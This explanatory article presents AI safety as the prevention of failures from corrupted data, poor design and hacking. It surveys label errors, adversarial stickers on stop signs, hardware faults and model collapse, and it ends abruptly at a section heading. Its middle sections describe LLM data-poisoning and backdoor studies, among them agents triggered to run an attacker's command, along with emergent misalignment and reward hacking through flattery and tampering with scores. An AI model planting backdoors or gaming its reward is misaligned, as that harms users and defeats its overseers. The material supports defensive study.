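# AI safety as the prevention of failures from corrupted data, poor design and hacking

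## What the definition claims and the terms it needs

AI safety is the field of research and engineering aimed at keeping artificial intelligence systems from causing harm. People define its scope differently, and CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, calls the term a "fuzzy catch-all" for a range of research problems. One common definition, narrower than most, is that AI safety is the prevention of failures that come from corrupted data, poor design or hacking. This definition is in general use, has no particular author, and is called "the three-source definition" here.

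The definition makes safety a matter of failures, so something has to go wrong in a system before there is a safety problem. It also sorts failures by cause, meaning where the trouble got in, rather than by who gets hurt or how badly. Engineers have a good reason to sort failures this way, since the repair depends on the cause.

A car's traffic-sign reader, which uses a camera and a program to identify signs, might mistake a stop sign for a speed-limit sign. This could happen because people mislabelled some stop signs in its training photographs, because nobody tested it in snow, or because someone put a sticker on the sign. The error looks the same to the driver in each case, but correcting the labels would not prevent errors caused by stickers, and a winter test drive would reveal a mislabelled photograph only by luck.

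### How a learned program is made, and where each cause enters

Nobody writes out rules for recognising a stop sign. In machine learning a computer extracts them from examples. The developers start with training data, $S$: photographs $x_1, \dots, x_n$, each with a label $y_i$ that names the sign in it. They also choose an objective, $L$, the quantity that training will make as small as possible (or, in other set-ups, as large as possible). For a program that names things, $L$ is usually an average penalty for wrong answers:

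$$L(g, S) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(g(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Here $g$ is any candidate program, and $\ell$ is the penalty for answering $g(x_i)$ when the label is $y_i$. Training adjusts a very large number of internal settings to find a candidate with a low $L$, which becomes the trained model, $f$. Once in a car, the model receives pictures, $x$, that were never in $S$, and returns an answer, $f(x)$.

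All of this relies on the assumption that a program with a low penalty on $S$ will also do well on $x$. The assumption usually holds, and *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) credits the method with tremendous success at finding accurate classifiers. But it is not guaranteed to hold. An introductory CSET brief points out that control theory lets engineers build aircraft systems with a guarantee of an extremely low chance of failure, and that machine learning has no similar guarantee.

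When the data are corrupted, the model trains on a different collection, $S'$, instead of $S$. The formula does not distinguish wrong labels from right ones, so training penalises the model for disagreeing with the wrong labels too. The amount of damage depends on which examples are mislabelled. If 3 percent of stop signs are labelled "speed limit" at random, a model that fits the data well will still rate "stop" as the most likely answer. But if the wrong labels are all on one kind of photograph, such as stop signs half hidden by leaves, the model learns to label those signs "speed limit".

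Some wrong labels get through even careful work. *The Mapillary Traffic Sign Dataset for Detection and Classification* (Ertler, Mislej and colleagues, 2019) describes 15 trained annotators who approved each image, drew a box around each sign, and then picked the sign's name from a list of templates. When a second annotator rechecked 26,000 signs, only 0.5 percent of the boxes needed correcting and the first pass had missed 0.89 percent of the signs, but the rate of false positives (boxes around things that were not signs) was 2.45 percent. Those figures cover errors in finding signs, the step before naming them. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) gives a rougher indication of how often names are wrong, based on more general image collections. Reviewers judged 6 of 200 sampled labels certainly wrong in COCO, a standard set of everyday photographs, and 3 of 200 in Cityscapes,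 a set of street scenes. Samples of that size leave a wide margin of error.

Poor design is a broader category. The objective $L$ itself may be wrong. If $\ell$ assigns the same loss to every confusion, training penalizes mistaking a stop sign for a speed-limit sign no more than mixing up two parking signs, even though the first mistake is more dangerous. Or the objective may be sound, but the developers have chosen the wrong camera, designed poor tests, or written faulty code between the model's answer and the brakes.

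The snow case is a design failure. An $S$ without snow is not corrupt, because every photograph in it matches its label. The fault is in the decision about what to collect and test. Such gaps are common. *Cross-domain Multi-step Thinking* (2024) tested its sign-recognition method on five datasets, including a standard German one, and acknowledged that all five came from sunny weather. In *Traffic Sign Detection under Challenging Conditions*, Temel, Chen and AlRegib (2019) found that, on average, severe conditions reduced two benchmark detectors' precision (the share of reported signs that are really there) by 29 percent and their recall (the share of real signs that are reported) by 68 percent.

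Snow does not always produce this result. *Multi-Modal Traffic Sign Detection with Semantic Attributes for Autonomous Driving* (Lazar, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) describes a system trained and tested for the chipmaker Qualcomm on driving data from more than 60 countries, in all weathers. The system missed 0.27 percent of signs in heavy snow and 0.52 percent in clear weather. Lazar and colleagues attribute the lower rate in snow to slower driving, which gives the system more frames of each sign. Their car also carries lidar, a laser rangefinder, so the wider data cannot be the only reason for the low miss rates. Another comparison in the paper keeps the sensors the same. A detector trained on pictures from 14 European countries scored 0.38 on Qualcomm's more varied pictures, on a scale where 1 is perfect, and 0.65 after further training on them. A gap of this kind, between the conditions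 of training or testing and the conditions of use, is called distribution shift.

The sticker leaves $S$, $L$ and $f$ unchanged. The attacker changes the input from $x$ to $x + \delta$, choosing $\delta$ to make the penalty $\ell(f(x+\delta), y)$ as large as possible, whereas training chooses $f$ to make the penalty small. Researchers studying such attacks must first decide which alterations to allow. The most common choice, used in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Large Perturbations* (2020), is to let the attacker change every pixel by no more than some small amount $\epsilon$. A sticker breaks that rule because it changes a few pixels by as much as the attacker likes. *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017) reports that black and white patches on a real stop sign caused the intended misreading in every laboratory image and in 84.8 percent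 of video frames from a moving car.

### From fault to harm

The 84.8 percent is a count of wrong answers inside a program, which may or may not lead a car to drive through a junction. Dependability engineering, the study of when people can justifiably trust a computer system, has separate terms for the wrong answer and its outcome. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avizienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) gave the standard account. A *failure* is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An *error* is the part of the system's internal state that may lead to a failure. A *fault* is the cause, or supposed cause, of an error.

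In the labelling case, the fault enters with the photographs and ends up in the trained model, where it can lie dormant for months until a half-hidden stop sign comes into view and activates it. The program now holds "speed limit" in memory, which is the error. The failure occurs if the car displays the wrong sign or fails to slow. This may not lead to harm, because the road may be empty or the driver may brake. Avizienis and colleagues do not make harm a separate step in their chain. They grade failures by their consequences, from minor to catastrophic, and define safety as the absence of catastrophic consequences for users and the environment. Treating harm as a fourth step is still useful, because the same misread sign can kill someone or have no consequences.

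Many errors do not become failures. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested published attacks that hide a sign from the software, including the 2017 sticker method, on four commercial car models. The makers keep their software secret, so the team designed its patterns against public models, hoping they would also work on the cars. In 28 of 30 combinations of car, sign and method, the attack had no effect. An attack that did work could succeed every time, but the overall success rate was 6.67 percent, compared with an average of 51.6 percent in the original papers.

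One likely reason is that the cars' software, once it detects a sign, stores the sign and its position until the car has passed. To hide a sign, an attacker therefore has to prevent detection at every look. If the chance of succeeding at a single look is $p$ and the car gets $k$ independent looks, the chance of hiding the sign throughout is $p^k$, which is about 12 percent for $p = 0.9$ and $k = 20$. Real looks are not independent, so the number is only an illustration. The same memory makes a fake sign easier to plant, because the attacker has to succeed only once. The chance of that is $1-(1-p)^k$, which is about 88 percent over twenty looks even for $p = 0.1$. A design feature that keeps one kind of error from causing a failure can turn a momentary error of another kind into a lasting failure.

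What counts as a failure also depends on where one draws the system's boundary. When the sign reader fails, the car that contains it has a fault in one of its parts. A system can also meet its written specification exactly and still fail, if the specification did not capture what people wanted from it. Avizienis and colleagues call this a specification fault, and they accept that people may recognise such a failure only afterwards and may disagree about whether it was one. A badly chosen $L$ closely fits this description. Without the concept of a specification fault, the three-source definition would have trouble counting a badly chosen $L$ as a cause of failure, since a model that minimises the wrong $L$ is doing what it was trained to do.

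They also divide the faults that people introduce into malicious ones, meant to cause harm, and non-malicious ones, which include both mistakes and deliberate decisions that turn out badly, such as leaving snow out of the tests to save money. This division does not match the three sources. Wrong labels, for example, may be an annotator's mistake or sabotage. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classifies attacks partly by the stage of the system's life, and an attack at the training stage can be both hacking and corrupted data. The sources overlap because "data" and "design" name where the cause enters, while "hacking" names a motive, so a count of incidents by source will depend on a rule for the shared cases.

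The overlap is greater for attacks on a system in use. In the 2004 vocabulary, an attack is a malicious fault from outside, and it generally needs a *vulnerability*, a fault already inside the system that lets the attack do damage. For example, a sticker on a sign can cause a misreading only if the model can be fooled by stickers. Anyone investigating the misread sign will find two faults, the attacker's and a weakness in the model that was probably introduced without malice. Which of them to call the cause is a matter of judgement.

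The vocabulary is still in use. *A Failure Mode Taxonomy and Severity Model for Ethereum Smart Contracts* (2026) applies it to programs that run on a blockchain. But it is not universal, and *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) follows an international standard under which an error can be a human action and a fault is the trace it leaves in the software, which nearly reverses the order.

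### Other ways of sorting the causes

Attempts to sort the dangers of AI by cause go back at least to *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI* (2015), by Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville. He asked how an AI system becomes dangerous and whether this happens before or after its release. The examples in the grid are his.

| | On purpose | By mistake | Environment | Independently |
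|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before release | An insider sabotages the software, or someone trains it on wrong data | Developers leave bugs or set goals that do not match human values | The system arrives complete from an unknown source | A self-improving system develops aims of its own |
| After release | Hackers alter the system, or someone feeds it false information | Undetected bugs surface, or the system misinterprets a command | A cosmic ray flips a bit in memory | A far more capable system strips out its built-in restraints |

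Hacking and poor design fit clearly into Yampolskiy's categories, but corrupted data does not. Deliberately wrong training data falls under "on purpose", while the swearing that IBM's Watson system picked up from bad data falls under "independently". Yampolskiy concedes that most problems could fit several categories. The cosmic ray fits the three-source definition poorly, unless weak shielding counts as poor design.

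Yampolskiy thought deliberately malevolent design was the most important problem in the field. A year later, in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) focused on accidents instead. They defined these as unintended and harmful behaviour that may emerge from poor design, and they supported work on security and privacy but left it to others. They sorted accidents by where the process went wrong, using an imaginary office-cleaning robot as an example. Its designers may have written the wrong objective, so that it knocks over a vase because that is faster, or switches off its own vision so that it finds no mess. They may have the right objective but be unable to check often enough whether the robot is meeting it. For example, the robot should bin sweet wrappers and keep lost phones, but it cannot ask about every object. Or the objective may be right but the learning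 may go wrong, through poor data, a model too simple for the job, or risky experiments such as putting a wet mop in an electrical socket.

Poor data are therefore a kind of design failure in this scheme, and hacking is outside it. "Accident" does not imply a breakdown. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) cites the 2016 categories and uses "accidental" for unintended harm, including harm from a system that carries out its task effectively. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) matches three of the scheme's problems to real cases and looks for what the categories leave out.

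CSET's brief groups problems by the property a system lacks: robustness (it stays within safe limits in unfamiliar settings), assurance (people can analyse and understand it) or specification (it does what its designers intended). This grouping would put deliberately wrong labels, snow and stickers all under robustness, which is reasonable for planning research but not much help in repairing the car.

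There are now broader definitions as well. Stanford HAI's *What is AI Safety?*, a glossary entry from the university's institute for human-centred AI, covers accidents, misuse such as fraud and cyberattacks, and loss of human control over systems that pursue goals in unsafe ways. The International AI Safety Report, an expert review for governments, also treats malicious use as a safety matter, according to *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025). Both would therefore include fraud committed with a chatbot that works as built, which the three-source definition leaves out because the chatbot has not failed.

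## Corrupted data, by accident and by attack

Data are corrupt when an accident or an attack makes them differ from what they are supposed to record. The same number of bad records can do very different amounts of damage, depending on how they got into the data.

### Wrong labels and missing records

Wrong labels are the best-measured kind of accident. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) looked for them in ten widely used test sets, the data developers use to evaluate a finished model. Because some sets were far too large to recheck by hand, the team had a model predict every label, flagged examples where the prediction differed from the given label, and showed flagged examples to five paid workers each. The workers confirmed about half of the flagged errors, which implied an average error rate of at least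 3.3 percent. The rate was 0.15 percent for a set of handwritten digits, about 6 percent for ImageNet (the standard photograph collection for comparing vision systems) and about 10 percent for a set of quick sketches.

The ImageNet figure turned out to be low. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) trained seven annotators to label the same images from scratch and found about 12 percent of the original labels wrong. The 2021 method could not catch a labeling error if the screening model made the same mistake. Volkov and colleagues also rewrote some class definitions, so the two figures do not measure quite the same thing. A third of the images show objects from more than one class, and 3.8 percent show nothing from any class, so no label could have been right for them.

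Errors in a test set distort the measurement of a model's performance without changing the model itself. Northcutt and colleagues found that, on mislabelled images, larger models scored higher than small ones against the wrong labels but lower against the corrected ones, because larger models are better at reproducing systematic labelling mistakes. Correcting the labels did not change ImageNet's model rankings, but a small standard network would have overtaken a larger one if the share of mislabelled images had been just 6 percent higher.

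Mislabeling is worse in test sets built to be difficult, because an image that every model seems to get wrong may have the wrong label. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) reports that the makers of ImageNet-Hard, a set of photographs that a strong model kept misclassifying, removed 2,280 images with debatable labels and still estimated that 14.7 percent of the remaining labels were wrong.

Tests for language models have the same problem, and developers often build new ones from old ones. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026) used the answers of 114 models to flag suspicious items in seven benchmarks. Of the flagged items, 81 percent were mislabelled or had no objective answer, compared with 3 percent of the rest. Some of the errors had been copied unchanged from the source datasets. Errors are hard even to count when the label records a preference. *First-Order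 In-Context Shapley* (2026) describes an audit of HH-RLHF, a collection of human judgements about which of two chatbot replies is better, that flagged 450 of 8,552 test pairs. One model judged the human choice wrong in 191 of the flagged pairs, but three models agreed that it was wrong in only 38.

Records can also be missing. The lack of snow in the previous section's photographs was a design fault, because it came from somebody's decision about what to collect. Missing records count as corruption when they should have been there and something removed them. The effect depends on whether the loss is related to what the records contain. A hospital monitor that drops one reading in ten at random still gives about the right average, but one that disconnects whenever staff rush a patient to intensive care makes the ward look healthier than it is. Measuring the rate of such losses requires an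 outside count of the records that should be there, because the data alone don't show it.

An unrepresentative dataset can be a case of either corrupted data or poor design. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (2024) gives the example of a developer who trains a model on news articles and, through imperfect curation, gathers mostly articles from one political side. Every article is genuine, but the collection misrepresents the balance of opinion. The data is corrupt if it was supposed to reflect that balance. If nobody specified a balance, the fault is in the specification, and the result is distribution shift.

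A sensor that sticks at a single value is easy to spot, but one that drifts by a fraction of a degree a month produces data that look like a real change. A faulty sensor can corrupt the training set $S$, and it can also corrupt the input $x$ to a model that was trained on clean data. Failure rates vary too much with the device and its upkeep for a general figure to mean much.

### Hardware that miscalculates

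In silent data corruption, a defective chip returns a wrong result without signaling an error. During training, this corrupts the calculations that determine how to adjust the model, but leaves the photographs and labels intact.

Large training runs use so many chips that silent data corruption happens regularly. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) cites figures from two companies. Meta attributed six unplanned interruptions to such corruption during 54 days of training Llama 3, whose largest version was trained on about 16,000 chips. Google estimated one event every week or two while training Gemini.

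Ma and colleagues studied the effects of these errors by obtaining 15 machines that had failed a cloud provider's checks and pairing each with a healthy one. Both machines in a pair trained the same model on the same data. The healthy machines all gave identical results, so any difference had to come from the faulty hardware. The worst machine got about 3 percent of the values wrong in one type of calculation, while three machines made no errors in that test. Errors came in bursts, and some values were off by a factor of more than 100.

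The effect on training was mostly mild. In a single step, the error was at most about 5 percent of the size of the correct adjustment. Models trained on faulty machines learned to predict text about as well as the others, though they ended up with different internal settings. The faults did more harm during fine-tuning, a shorter round of extra training on a narrower task. On some machines the training loss, a measure of how wrong the model's predictions are, suddenly spiked, and in some cases this ruined the model.

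Providers test machines before use by running a small training job and comparing the output with a known correct answer. This misses hardware that degrades later, and some of the 15 machines had passed at first. Other checks run during training. In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) look for suspicious adjustments and recompute the latest step when they find one. This worked on models of up to 1.3 billion parameters (internal settings). The check in *TrainSDC* (2026) caught 71 percent of deliberately injected faults in one small model and 63 percent in another, with one false alarm in 1,628 clean steps. It caught fewer than half of the faults that affected only ten values. Small faults are therefore the most likely to be missed. It is unclear how much they matter, because the drift that Ma and colleagues measured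 changed the models but did not make them obviously worse.

### Text written by models

A growing share of the text on the web comes from language models, and developers collect that text to train new models. Over the generations, rare expressions die out while common ones survive, even if the models make no mistakes. Suppose an expression appears in one of every thousand human sentences, and a model that has learned this frequency perfectly writes 1,000 sentences to train its successor. The chance that none of them contains the expression is $0.999^{1000}$, or about 37 percent, and in that case the successor cannot learn it.

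Numbers lose their spread in the same way. Each time a bell curve is fitted by maximum likelihood to $n$ samples from the previous one, the expected variance is multiplied by $1 - 1/n$. With 100 samples a round, about 61 percent of the variance remains after 50 rounds. Researchers call this narrowing *model collapse*. Both calculations assume the worst case, in which each generation learns only from the last. Developers who keep adding human text bring the lost expressions back.

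### Why aimed errors do more damage

In 1964 the statistician Peter Huber proposed a simple model of bad data:

$$P' = (1-\varepsilon)P + \varepsilon Q$$

Here $P$ is the distribution of the good data, $Q$ is the distribution of the bad data, $\varepsilon$ is the share of bad data, and $P'$ is the distribution the analyst sees. $Q$ can be any distribution, whether it comes from random noise, a stuck sensor or the strongest attack an adversary can devise.

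Take 100 readings of something whose true value is 50, and let five of them go wrong. If the five come out as 30, 70, 45, 60 and 45, they average 50 and the mean stays where it was. Random errors seldom cancel so neatly, but they do partly cancel. Five independent errors of typical size 20 usually move the mean by less than half a unit. If instead all five readings are 1,000, the mean becomes

$$\frac{95 \times 50 + 5 \times 1000}{100} = 97.5$$

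which is 47.5 too high. In general the mean moves by $\varepsilon(\mu_Q - \mu_P)$, the share of bad data times the distance between the two averages, so whoever controls $Q$ can push it as far as they like.

The median, the middle value when the readings are in order, barely moves. Five huge readings shift it by a few places among the good readings, whether each is 1,000 or a million. If the good readings follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the median rises by about 0.07. It stays within the range of the good readings as long as they are the majority.

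A stuck sensor can produce five readings of 1,000 as well as a saboteur can, so an accident is sometimes as bad as an attack. The difference is that an accident gives a $Q$ that nobody picked, and an attacker picks the $Q$ that does the most harm. An attacker can also choose where the bad data go. Let $t$ be some feature of an example, such as a sign half hidden by leaves. Among the examples with that feature, the share of bad data is

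$$\varepsilon_t = \frac{\varepsilon\,Q(t)}{(1-\varepsilon)\,P(t) + \varepsilon\,Q(t)}$$

Suppose 2 percent of stop signs are half hidden and 3 percent of all records are bad. If the bad records fall at random, 2 percent of them also show half-hidden signs, and $\varepsilon_t$ is still 3 percent. If an attacker makes every bad record a half-hidden stop sign labelled "speed limit", $\varepsilon_t$ is about 61 percent, and a model that fits the data well will misread half-hidden signs. If the feature never occurs in good data, $P(t)$ is zero and $\varepsilon_t$ is 100 percent, however small $\varepsilon$ is.

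### Data poisoning in language models

Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of training data to change how a model behaves. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the NIST classification of attacks by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), distinguishes poisoning that makes a model worse in general, poisoning that changes its answers to particular inputs, and *backdoor* poisoning. A backdoored model behaves normally until its input contains a trigger, such as a certain phrase. Good data contain few or no examples of the trigger, so a backdoor comes close to the case where $P(t)$ is zero.

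Until late 2025, experimenters usually assumed that an attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the training data. If so, large models would be safer, since one percent of a huge dataset is more than anyone could plausibly plant. In October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues from the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested the assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. In the main comparison, each model was trained on about 20 tokens (word fragments) per parameter, so the largest got more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text to plant a backdoor, which was meant to make a model write gibberish after a trigger phrase and behave normally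 otherwise.

The measure of success was perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. A rise of 50 after the trigger already meant visibly broken text. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 the rise exceeded 200 at every model size. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035 percent of the training text of the smallest models and 0.00016 percent of that of the largest, so success depended on the number of poisoned documents rather than their percentage. The formula for $\varepsilon_t$ suggests that this is because extra clean text dilutes the poison overall but adds no examples of what normally follows the trigger.

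Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They trained an existing model to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on the attack.

These results have limits. Gibberish is only a nuisance and is easy to notice. No model was larger than 13 billion parameters, and the models trained from scratch did not go through *post-training*, the later stages that turn a text predictor into an assistant. In a separate experiment, more training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor. Anthropic's account of the study adds that an attacker's main difficulty is getting chosen text into a training set. It calls poisoning "somewhat defense-favored" because the attacker must choose the text before defenders inspect the data. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026)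 describes a way to measure how much planted text gets past developers' filters, by tracking text that outsiders add to web pages as it is collected and filtered.

A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, addressed the two largest gaps, post-training and serious harm. They trained three small models on 100 billion tokens, 0.1 percent of them poisoned, and then used clean data to turn each model into an agent that types commands on a user's computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent run a program chosen by the attacker. When the trigger was a kind of text that users might naturally include in their requests, the 4-billion-parameter agent issued the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7 percent of test requests. The figure was 51.9 percent at 1.7 billion parameters and 13.1 percent at 0.6 billion. A rare trigger that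 the attacker would have to plant worked much less often, at 10.5 percent for the largest model.

The poisoned data made up 0.1 percent of 100 billion tokens, or 100 million tokens, about 240 times as many as in the 250 documents of the earlier study. But the largest model still issued the command some of the time when only 0.0005 percent of the data was poisoned, which is 500,000 tokens and close to the earlier amount. Ordinary tests did not reveal the poisoning: on general benchmarks taken before post-training, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models scored 58.5 percent and the clean one 58.3. These models are small, and nobody has published the same experiment at the scale of a commercial system, but the larger models tended to be more vulnerable.

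Poisoned training data can cause harm even without a backdoor trigger. In a 2025 study, Alber and colleagues put false medical articles in the Pile, a popular training set. Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* quotes the researchers as finding that replacing one million of 100 billion tokens, or 0.001 percent, with vaccine misinformation raised harmful content by 4.8 percent. The 2,000 articles this required cost five dollars to generate. The effect is much smaller than a backdoor's, as expected when the training data also include accurate articles on vaccines. But according to *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, the poisoned models did as well as clean ones on standard language benchmarks, so those tests did not reveal the poisoning. The researchers caught 91.9 percent of the harmful answers by checking the models' output against a database of established medical relationships.

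*Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* (Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues, 2026) reviews 41 security studies and concludes that 100 to 500 poisoned samples can be enough to compromise a medical AI system, typically with success rates of 60 percent or more. It estimates that a hospital would commonly take 6 to 12 months to notice. That estimate is based on eight invented scenarios and no recorded attack, so it is best read as a warning about weak monitoring. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* argues that for tools that look up documents or take actions, an attack on the finished system is often a more pressing risk than poisoning.

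### Accurate data that teach something harmful

Training data can cause harm without containing errors. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) describe experiments they first reported in February 2025. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for programming help, each answered with code that contained an undisclosed security hole. The model learned to write insecure code, but it also began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. On a set of selected questions, about 20 percent of its answers were malicious, compared with none before the training. For the later GPT-4.1, the figure was about 50 percent. The researchers call the effect *emergent misalignment*.

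In control experiments, training on secure code did not produce the effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, say for a class on security, so the code alone was not responsible. The effect seems to depend on what the whole exchange implies about the assistant, which is that it quietly harms people who ask for help. In another experiment, the training data were number sequences generated by a model instructed to be evil, with the instructions removed afterwards. Training on the numbers alone produced some malicious answers, mostly to questions in the same format as the training data.

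Other studies have reproduced the result. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports lower alignment scores after training on insecure code in all four model families tested, including two from the Chinese Qwen series. Teams whose work Betley and colleagues review got similar results with bad medical advice and risky financial advice. But the effect is uneven and depends on the model as well as the data. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that a model's internal activity on a question before the narrow training partly predicts how misaligned its answer will be afterwards. Much of the evidence comes from the same eight questions, with another model grading the answers.

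Diluting the bad data with good examples works better here than against a backdoor. In one of the reviewed studies, at least 75 percent of the coding examples had to be insecure before the effect appeared. This fits the contamination model, because without a trigger the good examples compete directly with the bad ones. Repairing a model after training is less dependable. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that a misaligned GPT-4o gave almost no malicious answers on the standard test after training on 10,000 examples of good behaviour, but that they returned on two of the eight questions when the prompt resembled the original coding data.

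Whether such data are "corrupted" depends on what they were supposed to be. If a developer wanted examples of helpful programming and somebody slipped in sabotaged answers, the data are corrupted in the same way as a mislabelled stop sign, because each sabotaged answer is implicitly labelled as helpful. But suppose a security team wants a model that writes insecure code so that it can test its defences. The team trains a model on examples of insecure code, and the model also learns to praise tyranny. These data are not corrupted, since every record is what the team intended. The fault is in the design, which wrongly assumed that the model would learn only to write insecure code.

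It is better to keep the narrow meaning of "corrupted", even though some harmful training data then belong under poor design. If the word covered any data that lead to a bad model, nobody could call data corrupt until the model had misbehaved. The word would then not explain the misbehavior, and checking the records against their source would no longer be a way to prevent it.

### Checking, tracing and certifying

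Validation, or checking records before use, works well for ordinary mistakes. Models can help by finding possible errors for people to judge. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) describes how models audited a test of medical calculations and flagged problems in 40 of its 55 question types. Physicians agreed with the audit in all seven cases they reviewed, which is encouraging, but the sample is small. Neither people nor models are reliable alone. When GPT-4o disagreed with trained annotators about difficult ImageNet images, the annotators accepted its view about half the time, and Volkov and colleagues conclude that labelling at this scale takes repeated passes.

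Validation is much less effective against poisoned data, because an attacker can make bad records look ordinary. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a test of filters on 100 poisoned examples hidden among 5,040 good ones. Most of the filters found none of the poisoned examples. The best filter missed most of them and scored 0.378, where 1 means finding them all with no false alarms. Stricter filters throw out more good data, and *TraceGuard* (2026) warns that they may remove more from some sources than from others, which can make the data unrepresentative in the way described earlier.

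Provenance records track where each item came from and who has changed it. A developer can use them to remove everything from a source that turns out to be bad, or to compare the current version of a web page with the one somebody approved. They do not show whether an item is true or prevent corruption by an insider, such as a technician whose job includes adding images to a hospital's archive. Abtahi and colleagues also point out that privacy law can keep hospitals from comparing patient records closely enough to notice a pattern.

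Robust statistics replace fragile calculations such as the mean with ones like the median, or limit how much any single example can change the model during training. They work well against extreme or rare values. But five readings of 53 among 95 good ones that average 50 would look unremarkable and still raise the mean by 0.15. These methods also rely on good examples outnumbering bad ones, and with a backdoor there are no good examples to compare against, because only the poisoned documents contain the trigger.

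Certified defences give a guarantee in place of a hope. The standard method divides the training data into separate shards, trains one model on each, and lets the models vote. Changing one record affects one shard and therefore, at worst, one vote. If that vote moves from the winning answer to the runner-up, the gap between them shrinks by two. So if the winner has $V_1$ votes and the runner-up $V_2$, no change to $k$ records can alter the result as long as

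$$V_1 - V_2 \ge 2k + 1$$

With a vote of 70 to 20, the answer is safe from any 24 changes. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) extended this from single answers to running text, where changing one word affects all the words after it. The method can also certify that an attacker cannot cause a particular harmful phrase to appear, which is often more useful than a guarantee that no word will change. For agents that call other software, it gave guarantees against changes to up to 0.5 percent of the dataset.

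The drawback is that every model has to run for every answer. To guarantee an answer against 250 poisoned documents, the winning answer would need a lead of at least 501 votes, which means training more than 500 models, each on a small part of the data. The guarantee is pessimistic, though, because it assumes that a single bad document can take over a whole model. In Ghitu and Wicker's tests, voting cut the success rate of backdoor attacks from between 40 and 48 percent to below 6 percent.

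Other methods try to certify a single model, which is computationally difficult. Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, proved that finding the smallest change to a dataset that would flip a given answer is NP-complete, even for linear classifiers, which separate two groups with a straight line. No known method solves such problems efficiently in every case, so the team computes upper and lower bounds on the size of that change. Most certificates assume that the attacker alters the data once, before training starts. Bose and Lessard (2025), in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, address systems that keep learning from users' feedback. An attacker can do much more damage to these systems by watching the model change and adjusting the poisoned data in response.

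A certificate of this kind limits how much an answer can change when somebody alters the data, but it is not evidence that the original answer was right. If all annotators make the same mistake about hidden stop signs, every shard will contain that mistake, and all the models will vote for the wrong answer.

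## Training goals that reward the wrong behaviour

A developer with accurate data and working code can still produce a bad model, because the training objective may differ from what people want. Let $U$ be how good a model's answer is for the person who asked, and $R$ the score that training is meant to raise. Nobody can work out $U$ for millions of answers, so developers use a *proxy* for $R$, something that usually correlates with $U$, such as a user's thumbs-up or whether a program passes its tests. In reinforcement learning, the method behind most of the cases below, a model generates answers, a scoring procedure rates them, and training makes the highly rated kind more likely.

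### Choosing harder by the proxy

Suppose a chatbot gives three kinds of reply to people who ask for comments on their work. The numbers are invented.

| Kind of reply | Share of replies | True value, $U$ | Users' rating, $R$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careless | 60% | 2 | 2 |
| Sound | 39% | 8 | 6 |
| Flattering | 1% | 0 | 9 |

The rating $R$ correctly ranks sound replies above careless ones, and these two kinds make up 99 percent of all replies. The other 1 percent are flattering replies, which $R$ rates highest. If the developer draws $n$ replies and keeps the one with the highest rating, the chance that it is a flattering reply is $1 - 0.99^n$.

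| Replies drawn, $n$ | Average $R$ of the winner | Average $U$ of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6 | 4.3 |
| 10 | 6.3 | 7.2 |
| 100 | 7.9 | 2.9 |
| 500 | 9.0 | 0.1 |

Picking the highest-rated of ten replies helps, because it removes careless replies while flattering ones are still rare. Picking the highest-rated of 100 leaves users worse off than not picking, even though the ratings are higher still. Training does not draw many replies and pick one, but it also favours highly rated replies, and more training favours them more strongly. A measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure, a pattern economists call Goodhart's law after Charles Goodhart.

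A developer who watches only $R$ sees steady progress down the table. Comparing $R$ with $U$ on 50 ordinary replies might not help, because there is a 60 percent chance that none of them is flattering. It would be more useful to check the replies with the highest scores.

A model that scores well on $R$ without doing what its designers wanted is *reward hacking*. Flattery is a mild form, and tampering with the scoring procedure is a more blatant one.

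### A sound objective and the wrong lesson

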